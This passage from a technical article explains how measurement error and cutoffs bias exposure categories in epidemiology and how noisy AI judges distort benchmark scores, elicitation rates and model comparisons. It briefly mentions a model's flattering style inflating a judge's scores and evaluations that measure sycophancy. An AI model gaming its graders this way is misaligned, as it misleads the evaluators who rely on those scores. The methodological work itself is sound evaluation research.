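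In the example of the analyst who relates benchmark scores to time saved, true ability had a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise had a standard deviation of 5, so the fitted slope kept 80% of its true size. The analyst could instead split the models into those that score above average and those that score below it, and compare the two groups. If ability and noise are both normally distributed (bell-shaped), about 15% of models land in the wrong group.

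If each point of ability saves two minutes a day, the true gap between the halves is 32 minutes a day and the recorded gap is 28.5 minutes, or 89% of the true gap. In general, the recorded gap equals the true gap multiplied by the square root of the attenuation factor, and √0.8 ≈ 0.89. Most of the models in the wrong half are close to average, so misplacing them hardly changes either half's mean.

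The result is different if time saved jumps at the average instead of rising steadily, so that every above-average model saves 32 minutes more than every below-average one. The same 15% of models are in the wrong half, but each now differs by the full 32 minutes from the correctly placed models in that half, and the recorded gap is only about 22.5 minutes, or 70% of the true gap. In this case the error rates are equal and the standard correction works.

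None of this is a good argument for cutting. The gap between two halves is a cruder quantity than a slope, and cutting discards information even when there is no noise. Cutting a normally distributed predictor at its average lowers its correlation with the outcome by a fifth, so detecting a weak relationship takes roughly 1.6 times as many observations. Errors may also matter less when the measurement is left uncut. Although self-reports classified 19% of obese people in US survey data as merely overweight, *Accuracy and usefulness of BMI measures based on self-reported weight and height* found that self-reported and measured BMI gave virtually the same estimates of how health risks vary with BMI.

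In *On the Simultaneous Effects of Model Misspecification and Errors-in-Variables*, Gustafson (2002) splits a fitted model's total error into a part from assuming the wrong shape and a part from noise, then varies the true relationship gradually from a straight line to a step. For a predictor cut into two categories, the error from the wrong shape shrank as the true relationship approached a step, but the error from noise grew. When the noise's standard deviation was three quarters of the predictor's, the total error eventually rose as the cut model came closer to being correct. For a predictor left as a number, the error from noise was the same whatever the true shape.

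### Why the choice of cutoff changes the answer

The investigators in the four-level example could have drawn the line elsewhere. Moving it changes the true odds ratio, the recorded one and the result of the correction with pooled error rates:

| Cutoff between levels | True odds ratio | Recorded odds ratio | "Corrected" odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.86 | 3.04 | 5.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.05 | 2.70 | 3.57 |
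| 3 and 4 | 2.67 | 2.35 | 3.16 |

The true odds ratio changes because each cutoff compares different people. The unexposed group contains only those at lowest risk when the cutoff is between levels 1 and 2, but also includes people whose risk is 30% when it is between levels 3 and 4. The cutoff also changes the effect of noise, because it determines who is close enough to be moved across it. At the lowest cutoff, everyone who is truly unexposed is at level 1, so specificity is 0.80 for both cases and non-cases. Only sensitivity differs, at 0.956 among cases and 0.924 among non-cases. The pooled correction still performs worst at this cutoff. It estimates that only 7.3% of cases are unexposed, when the true share is 10%, and small changes in a small share have a large effect on the odds ratio.

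Heavner and Burstyn (2015), in *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error*, examined the effect of the cutoff on a larger scale. They simulated 1,000,000 children, enough to make chance a minor concern, and gave each an exposure to a chemical that might influence autism. The recorded exposure included classical noise with a variance equal to 6%, 25% or 100% of the true exposure's variance. Children who scored at least 7 on an 18-point scale of early signs of autism were cases, and the rest were controls. Heavner and Burstyn split the recorded exposure into two categories at each of 61 cutoffs, from three standard deviations below the mean to three above. For each cutoff, they calculated the odds ratio, and the sensitivity and specificity separately for cases and controls.

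Sensitivity tended to be higher among cases and specificity higher among controls, even though the noise was the same in both groups. The differences grew with the amount of noise and the strength of the true association, and they were largest at extreme cutoffs. Investigators who distrust their measurements sometimes set a high cutoff to separate people who were clearly exposed from everyone else. Heavner and Burstyn warn that this can introduce bias in an unpredictable direction.

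The odds ratio also depended heavily on the cutoff. When the true relationship was linear, a plot of the odds ratio against the cutoff was U-shaped. For an association of moderate strength, cutoffs near the middle tended to give an odds ratio below 2, which epidemiologists often dismiss as unimportant, while extreme cutoffs gave a clear signal above 2. More noise lowered and flattened the curve. Studies that use different cutoffs and instruments could therefore appear to disagree even when they are measuring the same relationship, and a meta-analysis that combines them could find a curved relationship when the true one is linear.

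In one of Heavner and Burstyn's models, noise raised the odds ratio instead of lowering it, which they describe as contrary to intuition. They meant the exposure in this model to have no effect below a threshold one standard deviation below the mean. But their formula makes the exposure's contribution zero below the threshold and negative just above it, so the children at lowest risk are just above the threshold. When the cutoff is there too, noise moves some of these children into the unexposed group, which lowers that group's risk and widens the difference between the groups. Bias towards the null therefore also depends on the risk rising steadily with the exposure, and investigators rarely know whether it does.

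Heavner and Burstyn recommend reporting the odds ratio for a wide range of cutoffs, which makes it harder to try several cutoffs and publish only the most striking result. When the noise is small, the shape of the curve of odds ratios against cutoffs also gives some indication of how risk changes with exposure, but they consider it dangerous to infer any particular shape when the noise is large.

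### Pass marks on noisy ratings

The four-level table can also describe two AI models. Purely as an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a judge rates answers on a four-level quality scale and the evaluator passes those at level 3 or 4. The column of cases becomes 1,000 answers from model A, and the column of non-cases becomes 3,000 answers from model B. The judge rates an answer one level too high or too low with the same probabilities as before, whichever model wrote it. The results are:

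| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 43.3% | 26.7 points |
| Observed pass rate | 68% | 44% | 24 points |
| "Corrected" with pooled error rates | 72.5% | 42.5% | 30 points |

Here the error is in the outcome, and the models are the groups. The judge's sensitivity is higher for A and its specificity is higher for B, because a smaller share of A's good answers only just pass and a smaller share of B's bad answers only just fail. This difference arises even though the judge's scores are not biased towards either model's style, and hiding the models' names would not remove it. An evaluator who estimates the judge's error rates on both models' answers combined and applies them to each model will exaggerate A's lead.

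Evaluators apply pass marks to ratings of this kind. Anthropic's Bloom system generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, such as sycophancy, and has a judge score how strongly the behaviour appears in each transcript. Its main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts whose score reaches a threshold. When Anthropic compared 16 models on four behaviours, it used a threshold of 7 out of 10. Each test suite contained 100 transcripts, and the error bars showed the standard deviation across three repetitions. Repeating the test shows how much the rate varies by chance, but not how much noisy scores bias it, because the noise shifts the expected rate.

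Noise raises the measured rate of a rare behaviour, because far more transcripts score just below the threshold than just above it. Suppose one model's true scores average 4 and another's average 6, both with a standard deviation of 2, and the judge adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a score of 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour, the true rates are 6.7% and 30.9%, but the measured rates are 9.0% and 32.7%. The second model shows the behaviour 4.6 times as often as the first, but appears to do so only 3.6 times as often. The noise inflates the safer model's rate more, by a third.

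*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' scores for the same response varied when they rated it ten times with different random seeds. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale. Responses labelled "chosen" often received more than 8 out of 10, and those labelled "rejected" scored only slightly lower. If the pass mark fell in the middle of such a cluster, many scores would be close to it, so even small inconsistencies would change many verdicts.

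A ranking of models may be less affected by this than the gaps between them. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026), which tests how well AI models assess personality, calculates a success rate that depends on three pass marks. Its evaluators tried 27 combinations of pass marks on 27 models, much as Heavner and Burstyn tried 61 cutoffs. The rankings all correlated at 0.925 or more with the original. The top three models changed only when an answer needed at least 8 out of 10 from the judge, and at that level even the best model succeeded only about 4.7% of the time. The ranking therefore barely depends on where the pass marks are, but every combination used the same ratings, so this does not test the effect of noise in them.

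Rankings are less stable when judges differ in how often they use the middle of the scale. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) ranked the judges themselves by how closely their verdicts of 0, 0.5 or 1 matched the reference labels. When it merged the 0.5 verdicts into one of the other two categories, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (correlation 0.03). The scores of two judges that gave 0.5 more than a quarter of the time rose by 12 and 13 percentage points.

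Evaluators can avoid a pass mark by comparing average ratings, which Bloom also supports. If the noise were classical, the difference between two averages would be right in expectation. But noise on a short rating scale is not classical, because errors can only lower a rating at the top and raise one at the bottom. In the four-level illustration, the true average ratings are 3.00 and 2.33, and the observed ones are 2.94 and 2.35. The difference shrinks by 12%, slightly more than the 10% shrinkage in the difference between pass rates. Averages work better on a scale long enough that few answers are near either end, a condition that isn't met when scores cluster at the top.

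Another reason to keep the ratings is that a pass rate alone cannot show how many answers were close to the cutoff. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as a hidden score compared with a single cutoff. Stretching the scores away from the cutoff, or squeezing them towards it, changes no verdict, so someone who has only the verdicts cannot detect it. A third grade, such as "partly met", adds a second cutoff, which makes any such change detectable if the scores follow a normal distribution and the cutoffs stay fixed.

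Cole tested this on answers to mathematics and science questions that a judge had marked on seven criteria. The scores were artificially stretched on each criterion in each subject, and all 14 stretches were undetectable from pass-or-fail marks but detectable with three grades. With 1,024 answers and scores stretched by half, a test given both score distributions would detect the change at least 96.5% of the time. Cole therefore advises keeping at least three grades. More grades still cannot distinguish a real improvement from a flattering style that raises the judge's scores on every criterion in the same pattern. To distinguish them, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the judge.

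## Exposures with three or more categories and the corrections that work for them

Researchers often sort an exposure into more than two categories, such as light, moderate and heavy drinking, or fifths of a population ranked by fibre intake. Non-differential error can then move some comparisons away from the null, because people misclassified into one category can come from any of the others. With only two categories, this error mixes the two groups and draws their observed risks together.

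Suppose there are 1,000 light, 1,000 moderate and 1,000 heavy drinkers, whose risks of a disease are 10%, 20% and 90%. On a questionnaire, 30% of the heavy drinkers who later fall ill, and 30% of those who don't, understate their drinking and are classed as moderate. Everyone else answers accurately.

| Category | True risk | True risk ratio | Recorded people | Recorded cases | Recorded risk | Recorded risk ratio |
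|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 1.0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 20% | 2.0 | 1,300 | 470 | 36% | 3.6 |
| Heavy | 90% | 9.0 | 700 | 630 | 90% | 9.0 |

The 300 misplaced heavy drinkers add 270 cases to the moderate group. This makes the moderate and heavy groups more alike, as we would expect from the two-category rule, but it also moves the moderate group away from the light one. The same error can also produce an effect where there is none. If moderate drinking were no riskier than light drinking, the recorded risk among moderate drinkers would still be 28%, nearly three times the risk among light drinkers. A risk that increases only with heavy drinking would then appear to rise gradually. Mixing the groups is certain to create no difference only when all three have the same risk.

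### When a trend keeps its direction

Researchers usually also test for a trend by scoring the categories 0, 1 and 2 and fitting a straight line. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990) published examples in which non-differential misclassification reversed the direction of such a trend. A more extreme error would do the same in the drinking study. If 90% of heavy drinkers claim to be light drinkers, the recorded risks are 48%, 20% and 90%, but only 100 people are left in the heavy category. A line fitted to all 3,000 people falls by 11 percentage points per category, although the true line rises by 40.

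In a reply to Dosemeci and colleagues, Gilbert argued that their examples depended on systematic errors, and pointed out that the recorded exposure did not rise steadily with the true one. Weinberg and colleagues (1994) proved a theorem based on this observation in *When will nondifferential misclassification of an exposure preserve the direction*. The trend cannot reverse if the error is non-differential, the true risk only rises or only falls with the exposure, and the average recorded exposure rises with the true exposure. This holds even if some of the error is systematic.

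The reason is that, under non-differential error, the recorded exposure and the outcome are related only through the true exposure. Their covariance therefore equals the covariance of two averages, both taken at each true level:

cov(W, Y) = cov(average W given X, average Y given X)

If both averages rise with X, their covariance cannot be negative. In the reversed example, the average recorded score is 0 for light drinkers, 1 for moderate drinkers and 0.2 for heavy drinkers, so it does not rise across all three categories. A positive correlation between true and recorded exposure does not rule out a negative covariance. That correlation is 0.15 in the reversed example, and Weinberg and colleagues also showed with an example that a positive correlation is not enough.

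Under this condition, misclassification can change the shape of a trend but not its direction. In the original example, where 30% of heavy drinkers end up in the moderate category, the average scores are 0, 1 and 1.7. The fitted line rises by 39 points per category instead of 40, but the risk ratio for moderate drinkers increases from 2.0 to 3.6.

Misclassification can even make a trend easier to detect. If every moderate drinker were misclassified as light, the correlation between category and disease would rise from 0.67 to 0.72, because the moderate drinkers' risk is much closer to the light drinkers' than a straight line implies.

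### Why calibrating first and cutting afterwards barely helps

Many exposures with several categories start as numbers, so one option is to correct the numbers before dividing them into categories. The usual method is regression calibration, which replaces each recorded value with the best prediction of the true one. The analyst regresses the true value on the recorded one in a sample of people whose true values are known, then uses the fitted line to predict the true value for everyone in the main analysis. If nobody can observe the true value, a second measurement can take its place in the regression, provided its errors are independent of the errors in the first.

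If people eat 20 grams of fibre a day on average and the attenuation factor is 0.5, someone whose diary shows 30 grams gets a calibrated value of 25. For a numerical exposure with classical error, using the calibrated values in the regression gives the same slope as dividing the uncorrected slope by the attenuation factor.

But calibration moves everyone the same fraction of the way towards the average, so it doesn't change their order. A person whose diary shows 26 grams gets 23, which is still below 25. When the analyst then divides people into fifths, each fifth contains the same people as before. Dalen, Buonaccorsi and colleagues (2006), in *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure*, simulated 100,000 people. The true difference in average outcome between the top and bottom fifths was 1.96. With a reliability of 0.5 and two measurements per person, the estimate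 was 1.61 with or without calibration. At a reliability of 0.2, it was 1.14 both ways.

Calibration can change people's order slightly when some have more measurements than others, because it pulls less reliable averages further toward the overall mean. In a simulation where 20% of people had five measurements and the rest had one, calibration left 89% of people in the same fifth. The share in the correct fifth was 44% with or without calibration, and the estimate rose only from 1.45 to 1.47.

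Calibration helps more when another variable predicts the true exposure well, because the predictions then contain new information about who ranks above whom. With a variable correlated at 0.7 with the exposure, the estimate rose from 0.68 to 0.84, still below the true value of 1.05.

Dalen and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 898 Norwegian women who had filled in a food questionnaire twice. Calibration strengthened the association between folate intake and depression when folate was a continuous variable, lowering the odds ratio per 10 micrograms per megajoule from 0.70 to 0.62. The odds ratio for the highest fifth of intake against the lowest was 0.57 both before and after calibration.

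One remedy is to keep the groups but correct their positions on the scale. The analyst gives everyone in a fifth the median calibrated intake of that fifth. Calibration brings the medians closer together, which makes the slope steeper. In the simulation with a reliability of 0.5, this raised the slope from 0.51 to the true 0.76. A graphical method by MacMahon and colleagues similarly plots each group's risk against the group's average on a second measurement, which does not share the errors that helped put people in that group.

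Neither method moves misclassified people into the right group. In *Modelling non-linear exposure–disease relationships in a large individual participant meta-analysis*, Strawbridge (2011) found that MacMahon's plots recovered most shapes reasonably well but did badly when risk rose only above a threshold, because each recorded group contained people from both sides of the threshold.

If the exposure and its error are normally distributed and the outcome is linear in the exposure, the gap between two fifths can also be corrected by dividing it by the square root of the attenuation factor. Measurement error shrinks this gap by the same proportion as the gap between two halves. For example, averaging two measurements, each with a reliability of 0.5, gives an attenuation factor of 2/3. Dividing the observed gap of 1.61 by √(2/3) gives 1.97, close to the true 1.96. Keogh and White give a correction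 of this kind for a trend across equal-sized groups, and note that it is smaller than the correction for a numerical exposure. This kind of correction does not apply to groups defined by fixed cutoffs, such as a BMI of 30.

### Methods that repair the categories

Strawbridge compared several corrections on the same simulated data. Each study had 5,000 people, and the noise in the measured exposure was as large as the true variation. The odds of disease doubled with each standard deviation of true exposure, and about 9% of people fell ill. A tenth of the people had a second measurement, and nobody's true exposure was known. The table gives the odds ratio for people above the cutoff against people below it, converted from the average log odds ratio over 1,000 studies.

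| Method | Cutoff at the mean | Cutoff one standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|
| True exposure | 3.02 | 3.22 |
| No correction | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| Calibrate, then cut | 2.15 | 2.49 |
| Cut, then calibrate | 4.66 | 7.96 |
| Simulation extrapolation | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Multiple imputation | 3.03 | 3.23 |
| Moment reconstruction | 3.03 | 3.22 |

Calibrating a measurement before categorising it makes no difference when the cutoff is the mean, because calibration moves no one across the mean. At a higher cutoff it makes some difference, but it also shrinks the top group, since calibrated values are less spread out than true ones. At a cutoff two standard deviations above the mean, 2.3% of people are truly exposed but only 0.2% of calibrated values exceed the cutoff. Many of Strawbridge's simulations failed at that cutoff because the exposed group was empty. Natarajan, who had proposed the method,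 had tested it at the same cutoff without mentioning such failures.

The alternative is to categorise the noisy measurement first, then replace each person's category with the probability that someone in that category is truly exposed. This assumes non-differential error, but categorising a noisy measurement makes the error differential. The estimate is therefore too high, for the same reason that the correction with pooled error rates was too high in the four-level example. At the higher cutoff, it is more than twice the true odds ratio.

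Simulation extrapolation (SIMEX), which METR used for task lengths, adds extra noise to the data and extrapolates the results back to zero noise. Strawbridge adapted it to categories by adding noise to the numbers and then categorising them at the original cutoff. He did this 100 times at each of several noise levels and fitted a curve to the average results.

The method's weak point is the curve. The quadratic that Strawbridge used does not bend enough near zero noise, so it stops short of the true value. A more flexible curve fitted the averages very well, but often failed to converge or gave drastically different answers after small changes in the data. The method did better when the outcome was numerical and true exposures were known for a tenth of the people. It then raised an estimate from 1.13 to 1.41, still below the true value of 1.60.

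Multiple imputation treats the true exposure as missing data. The analyst estimates how the true exposure depends on both the recorded exposure and the outcome. For each person, the analyst predicts a true value, adds a random draw for the variation the prediction doesn't explain, and assigns the result to a category. After fitting the main model, the analyst repeats these steps with new draws and averages the estimates. Strawbridge used 90 repetitions when 90% of people lacked a second measurement. The margin of error combines the variation between repetitions with the ordinary sampling error within each one.

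Imputing the exposure from the record alone would make its association with the outcome too weak, so the imputation uses the outcome as well. Suppose two people have the same record, just below the cutoff, and only one of them falls ill. If risk rises with exposure, the one who falls ill is more likely to be truly above the cutoff. The imputation also draws values at random, which restores the spread that calibration removes.

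Moment reconstruction also uses the outcome, but has no random element. It adjusts the recorded values so that their average and their variance match those of the true exposure, separately for people with and without the disease:

reconstructed value = true average + G × (recorded value − recorded average)

Both averages are for people with the same outcome, and G is the standard deviation of the true exposure among those people divided by that of the recorded exposure. With classical error, the analyst can estimate the average and standard deviation of the true exposure from repeated measurements. In Strawbridge's setting, the method multiplies distances from the average by a G of about 0.71, so it shrinks them less than calibration does, where the multiplier is 0.5. The method also moves sick people's values towards the average for sick people and healthy people's values towards the average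 for healthy people, so two people with the same recorded exposure but different outcomes get different values and can end up in different categories.

Imputation and moment reconstruction also worked when Strawbridge divided the exposure into fifths. The true log odds ratio for the top fifth against the middle one was 1.01. The estimate was 0.69 without correction, 1.01 with imputation and 0.99 with moment reconstruction. Keogh and colleagues, including Strawbridge, also concluded that imputation and moment reconstruction perform well, but that calibration and SIMEX do not adequately correct the bias.

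The corrected estimates vary more from study to study. For the odds ratios in the table, the standard deviation of the log odds ratio at the mean cutoff was 0.11 without correction, 0.20 with imputation and 0.16 with moment reconstruction. Removing the bias is worth this extra variation when the uncorrected bias is 0.34. In another set of simulations, the association was weaker and the uncorrected bias was 0.19. The typical error there, combining bias and random variation, was 0.22 without correction and 0.19 with imputation, so imputation reduced it only slightly.

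Keogh and White found a similar loss of precision in real data from 305 people with colorectal cancer and 1,222 without it. They treated fibre intake as a number, and the uncorrected odds ratio for eating about 40% more fibre was 0.82. Calibration changed this to 0.75, and moment reconstruction and imputation both changed it to 0.73. The standard errors from the last two methods were more than a third larger than those from calibration, because these methods allow the error to differ between cases and controls. For a numerical exposure with non-differential error, calibration is more efficient.

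The corrected results in the fibre study also depend heavily on an assumption that repeated measurements cannot test. Only 399 people kept a second diary, and the corrections assumed that its errors were independent of those in the first. Comparisons of such diaries with urine tests for other nutrients suggest that the errors correlate at about 0.5, because people repeat their mistakes. If that correlation held for fibre and the diaries were otherwise unbiased, the calibrated odds ratio would be 0.58 instead of 0.75.

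The evidence for imputation and moment reconstruction has another gap. Researchers often use categories to avoid assuming that risk follows a straight line, but Strawbridge's simulations all used a straight line (on the log-odds scale, when the outcome was disease). Keogh and White warn that if the true relationship is curved, the methods bias the result towards linearity, although they may still reveal a strong curve. The drinking example, where risk jumps from 20% to 90%, is well outside the conditions Strawbridge tested.

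Dalen, Buonaccorsi and colleagues (2009), in *Correction for misclassification of a categorized exposure in binary regression*, use repeated measurements to estimate the distribution of the true exposure separately for people with and without the disease, rather than correcting each person's value. They then calculate the odds ratios from the share of each distribution that falls in each category. One version of the method assumes a particular shape for the distributions, and its results depended heavily on whether that shape was right. A version without that assumption gave more variable estimates but performed best overall, with the largest gains when the effects or the errors were large.

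### A table of error rates for every pair of categories

Misclassification probabilities offer a way to correct the categories directly, even if they never came from a number. For K categories, the analyst needs a K-by-K matrix, M, whose entries give the chance that someone in each true category ends up in each recorded one. For two categories, this is just sensitivity, specificity and their complements. The relation between true and recorded shares is

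recorded shares = M × true shares

so multiplying the recorded shares by the inverse of M recovers the true ones, provided M has an inverse.

In the drinking study, the questionnaire recorded 100 light, 470 moderate and 630 heavy drinkers among people who fell ill. It correctly classifies only 70% of heavy drinkers, so the true number of heavy drinkers is 630 / 0.7 = 900. The other 270 were recorded as moderate, which leaves 200 true moderate drinkers. The same calculation for people who stayed healthy gives 900 light, 800 moderate and 100 heavy drinkers, which recovers the original risks of 10%, 20% and 90%.

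The same matrix works for cases and non-cases here because the example has non-differential error. If the categories come from cutting a noisy number, the analyst needs a separate matrix for each group. Keogh and colleagues point out that even then the matrix approach yields only odds ratios, and that imputation and moment reconstruction adjust more easily for other variables. The matrix approach also needs a lot of data. Each column of the matrix must add up to 1, so five categories have 20 separate error rates to estimate, or 40 if cases and non-cases differ.

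A version of SIMEX also uses the matrix. It adds more misclassification to the recorded categories, then extrapolates back to no misclassification. It assumes the same error rates for cases and non-cases, and Strawbridge reports that it performed poorly.

### Graders with more than two verdicts

Lee and colleagues apply the matrix correction to AI judges that choose among several grades instead of marking answers right or wrong. Here the categories belong to the outcome rather than the exposure, and the aim is to estimate how many answers deserve each grade. The evaluator estimates M from a calibration set with human grades, then multiplies the judge's distribution of grades by the inverse of M.

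They tested this on simulated reviews with six grades, using a judge that favours the middle of the scale. Each run had 1,000 items and a calibration set of 200. The averages over ten runs were:

| Grade | True number | Judge's number | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 39.8 | 53.7 |
| Reject | 150 | 127.1 | 149.9 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 321.6 | 279.9 |
| Weak accept | 250 | 311.7 | 264.5 |
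| Accept | 200 | 156.5 | 195.0 |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43.2 | 57.0 |

Whether the correction is worth making depends on what the evaluator wants to report. It raises the share of items graded "accept" or better from the judge's 20% to 25%, which is the true figure. But it makes the average grade, on a scale from 1 to 6, slightly less accurate. The judge's average of 3.547 was already almost exactly right, since the true average is 3.550, and the corrected average is 3.568. The judge gives too many middle grades, but when the true average is near the middle of the scale, this lowers high grades about as much as it raises low ones, so the average barely changes. For a model whose answers were mostly excellent, the same error would lower the average.

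The correction also adds noise. For "weak reject", the average corrected count was about as far from the true count as the judge's average count, but its standard error over the ten runs was 11.8, compared with 3.4 for the judge's. This implies that a single run would typically be off by about 40 items after correction and about 25 before. For "weak accept", where the judge's bias was much larger, the correction helped even in a single run.

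Part of the noise comes from rare grades. If the calibration set resembles the test set, only about ten of its 200 items are true "strong rejects", and all the error rates in that column of the matrix have to be estimated from those ten. Lee and colleagues recommend having enough calibration examples in every category. If some grades are rare, they suggest merging them or restricting the matrix, for instance by assuming that the judge is never wrong by more than a grade or two. A five-point rating scale would have the same problem, with 20 error rates to estimate instead of 30.

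Difficulty bands are closer to the drinking study, because the band is itself the exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators sort 3,000 questions into easy, medium and hard before a model answers them. Each band truly contains 1,000 questions, and the model fails 10%, 20% and 90% of them respectively. If the annotators put 300 hard questions in the medium band, and the model fails 90% of those too, its failure rate on "medium" questions will be 36% instead of 20%. A model whose performance drops sharply only on hard questions will then seem to decline more gradually.

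In practice, the misplaced questions are probably among the easier of the hard questions. If the model fails 70% of them instead of 90%, its failure rate is 32% in the medium band and rises to 99% in the hard band, because the questions left there are harder on average. The annotators' mistakes then make the model look worse in both bands, although its overall failure rate is unchanged.

A second annotator could provide the repeated measurement that the corrections need, ideally by rating difficulty on a fine scale instead of choosing a band. But if both annotators judge difficulty by the length of the question, they will tend to misplace the same questions, and the correction will be too small.

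## What an imperfect grader does to a score and to a comparison of models

A raw score consists of the correct answers that a grader passes and the incorrect ones that it lets through. On average, it follows the earlier formula for a recorded risk, with answers in place of patients:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

This rearranges to p = (1 − q0) + J × θ. The judge that Lee and colleagues use as their example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, gives these results for every 100 answers:

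| True accuracy | Correct answers passed | Incorrect answers passed | Raw score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 30% | +30 |
| 60% | 54 | 12 | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75% | 0 |
| 80% | 72 | 6 | 78% | −2 |
| 100% | 90 | 0 | 90% | −10 |

The judge converts true accuracies of 0% to 100% into scores of 30% to 90%. Two models with true accuracies of 60% and 80% score 12 points apart instead of 20, because the difference is multiplied by J, which is 0.6. If one developer's models improve from 60% to 80% over time, their scores also rise by only 12 points.

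This judge inflates scores when the true accuracy is below 75% and deflates them when it is above. At 75%, the incorrect answers that slip through exactly offset the correct answers that the judge rejects. Setting p equal to θ gives the general crossover point:

crossover = (1 − q0) / ((1 − q0) + (1 − q1))

For this judge, that is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. The crossover is low when the grader is strict. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98, it is about 9%, so this grader understates the scores of nearly all models that people are likely to test.

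Adding test questions narrows the confidence interval around the biased score but does not remove the bias. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval around a raw score of 66% runs from about 57% to 75%, which includes the true score of 60%. With 10,000 questions, the interval runs from 65% to 67% and no longer includes 60%.

### Error rates that differ between models

So far the judge has had the same error rates for both models, which keeps them in the right order as long as J is positive. Now suppose the weaker model writes so confidently that the judge catches only 30% of its mistakes, so specificity for that model is 0.3. Its score becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82%, which ranks it above the better model, whose score is still 78%.

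To reverse a true gap of 20 points, the grader's specificity on the weaker model's answers must fall a long way, from 0.7 to below 0.4. But adjacent models on a leaderboard are often only a point or two apart. If the weaker model's true accuracy were 78%, it would score higher than the better model once that specificity fell below about 0.65.

The size of such a distortion follows from each model's signed error, which is the share of its answers that the grader wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly fails:

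b = (1 − θ) × (1 − q0) − θ × (1 − q1)

Each raw score is the true accuracy plus b. Subtracting one model's score from another's therefore gives

measured difference = true difference + (b for model A − b for model B)

In the original example, b is −2 points for the better model and +6 for the weaker one, so the measured difference is 20 − 8 = 12 points. If the judge's specificity for the weaker model falls to 0.3, that model's b rises to +22 and the measured difference becomes 20 − 24 = −4 points. The identity also applies when the judge's error rates are the same for both models. In that case b still differs, because the weaker model produces more incorrect answers that the judge can wrongly accept.

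We can't detect this distortion from the judge's overall agreement with the truth, because agreement depends on the total number of mistakes, while b depends on the difference between the two kinds. For example, a judge can be right about 90% of each model's answers and still add 20 percentage points to model A's lead over model B, if all its mistakes about A are undeserved passes and all its mistakes about B are undeserved fails.

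### One scorer, six prompts

A comparison can also be between different prompts given to the same models. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Follow-up prompts put different kinds of pressure on the models, and an automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. The scorer applied fixed rules and sent ambiguous responses to a language model. A "positive" here is an unsupported claim, so a high rate is bad.

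To check the scorer, Crayton had another language model, Mistral Large 3, label 288 responses, 48 for each prompt. The scorer agreed with it on 92.4% of them. Its F1, a common summary that averages sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.916. Most evaluators would be happy with that, but the errors were spread unevenly:

| Prompt | Claims wrongly flagged | False-positive rate | Claims missed | Signed error in points |
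|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 | 33.3% | 0 | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 | 2.6% | 3 | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 | 4.0% | 0 | +2.1 |
| Existence | 3 of 32 | 9.4% | 1 | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 | 17.9% | 0 | +10.4 |
| Authority | 1 of 20 | 5.0% | 0 | +2.1 |

These counts are small. A test of whether all six false-positive rates could be equal gave p = 0.105, so the table alone does not establish that they differ. The F1 also depended on which responses Crayton chose to check. In another sample of 550, chosen to include many difficult cases, the same scorer's F1 was only 0.669.

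The stronger evidence comes from a third sample, in which Crayton had every response labelled for 300 model-question pairs under four prompts. Compared with a neutral request to reconsider, a prompt expressing certainty in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points by the scorer's labels, but by only 2.3 by Mistral's (confidence interval −3.2 to 7.8). The scorer's estimate of the effect was therefore 7.0 points too high (interval 1.3 to 12.8). In two other comparisons, the direction of the effect was the same with both sets of labels. One effect was 11.3 points with the scorer's labels and 7.0 with Mistral's, and the other was −16.3 and −16.7.

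Crayton also tried to correct the 11.3-point effect, the difference between the neutral prompt and a "confidence" prompt that insists the invented thing exists and asks for an unhedged answer. The correction inverts the raw-score formula separately for each prompt, using error rates from the sample of 288. The corrected effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful. It is this wide because specificity for the "confidence" prompt rests on 28 responses, five of them wrongly flagged (see the table). If the scorer had wrongly flagged four instead of five, the corrected effect would have been 5.7 points.

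The reference labels are the study's weak point because no person produced any of them. A second language model, MiniMax M3, labelled the same 1,200 responses, and its labels also gave an effect of 2.3 points for expressed certainty. But the two raters disagreed on 4.75% of labels, and changing seven of Mistral's 600 labels in that comparison would bring the effect to zero. The raters could also make the same mistakes, which comparing their labels would not reveal. The study shows that the scorer and the raters lead to different answers to the question, but it does not show how accurate the raters are.

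### Whether judges favour their own family

A judge that prefers answers from its own developer's models would be an obvious source of unequal signed errors. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, looked for this in MT-Bench, an older benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 judged pairs of answers. They added terms for the judge's habits to a standard model of contests:

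log-odds that A beats B = ability of A − ability of B + position effect + judge's affinity for A − judge's affinity for B

They also included a term for length. The estimated affinity for models from the judge's own family was 0.411. With that affinity, a model from the judge's family would have a 60% chance of beating an equally able model from another family, instead of 50%.

This estimate calls for caution, partly because Katoch and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. If favouritism had inflated the affiliated models' ratings, correcting for it should have lowered them, yet those ratings rose the most after all the corrections were applied. Even in principle, verdicts from GPT-4 alone can be used to estimate only the sum of a model's ability and the judge's affinity for it, because a better model and a favoured one both win more often. Separating the two requires human labels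 or judges from other model families.

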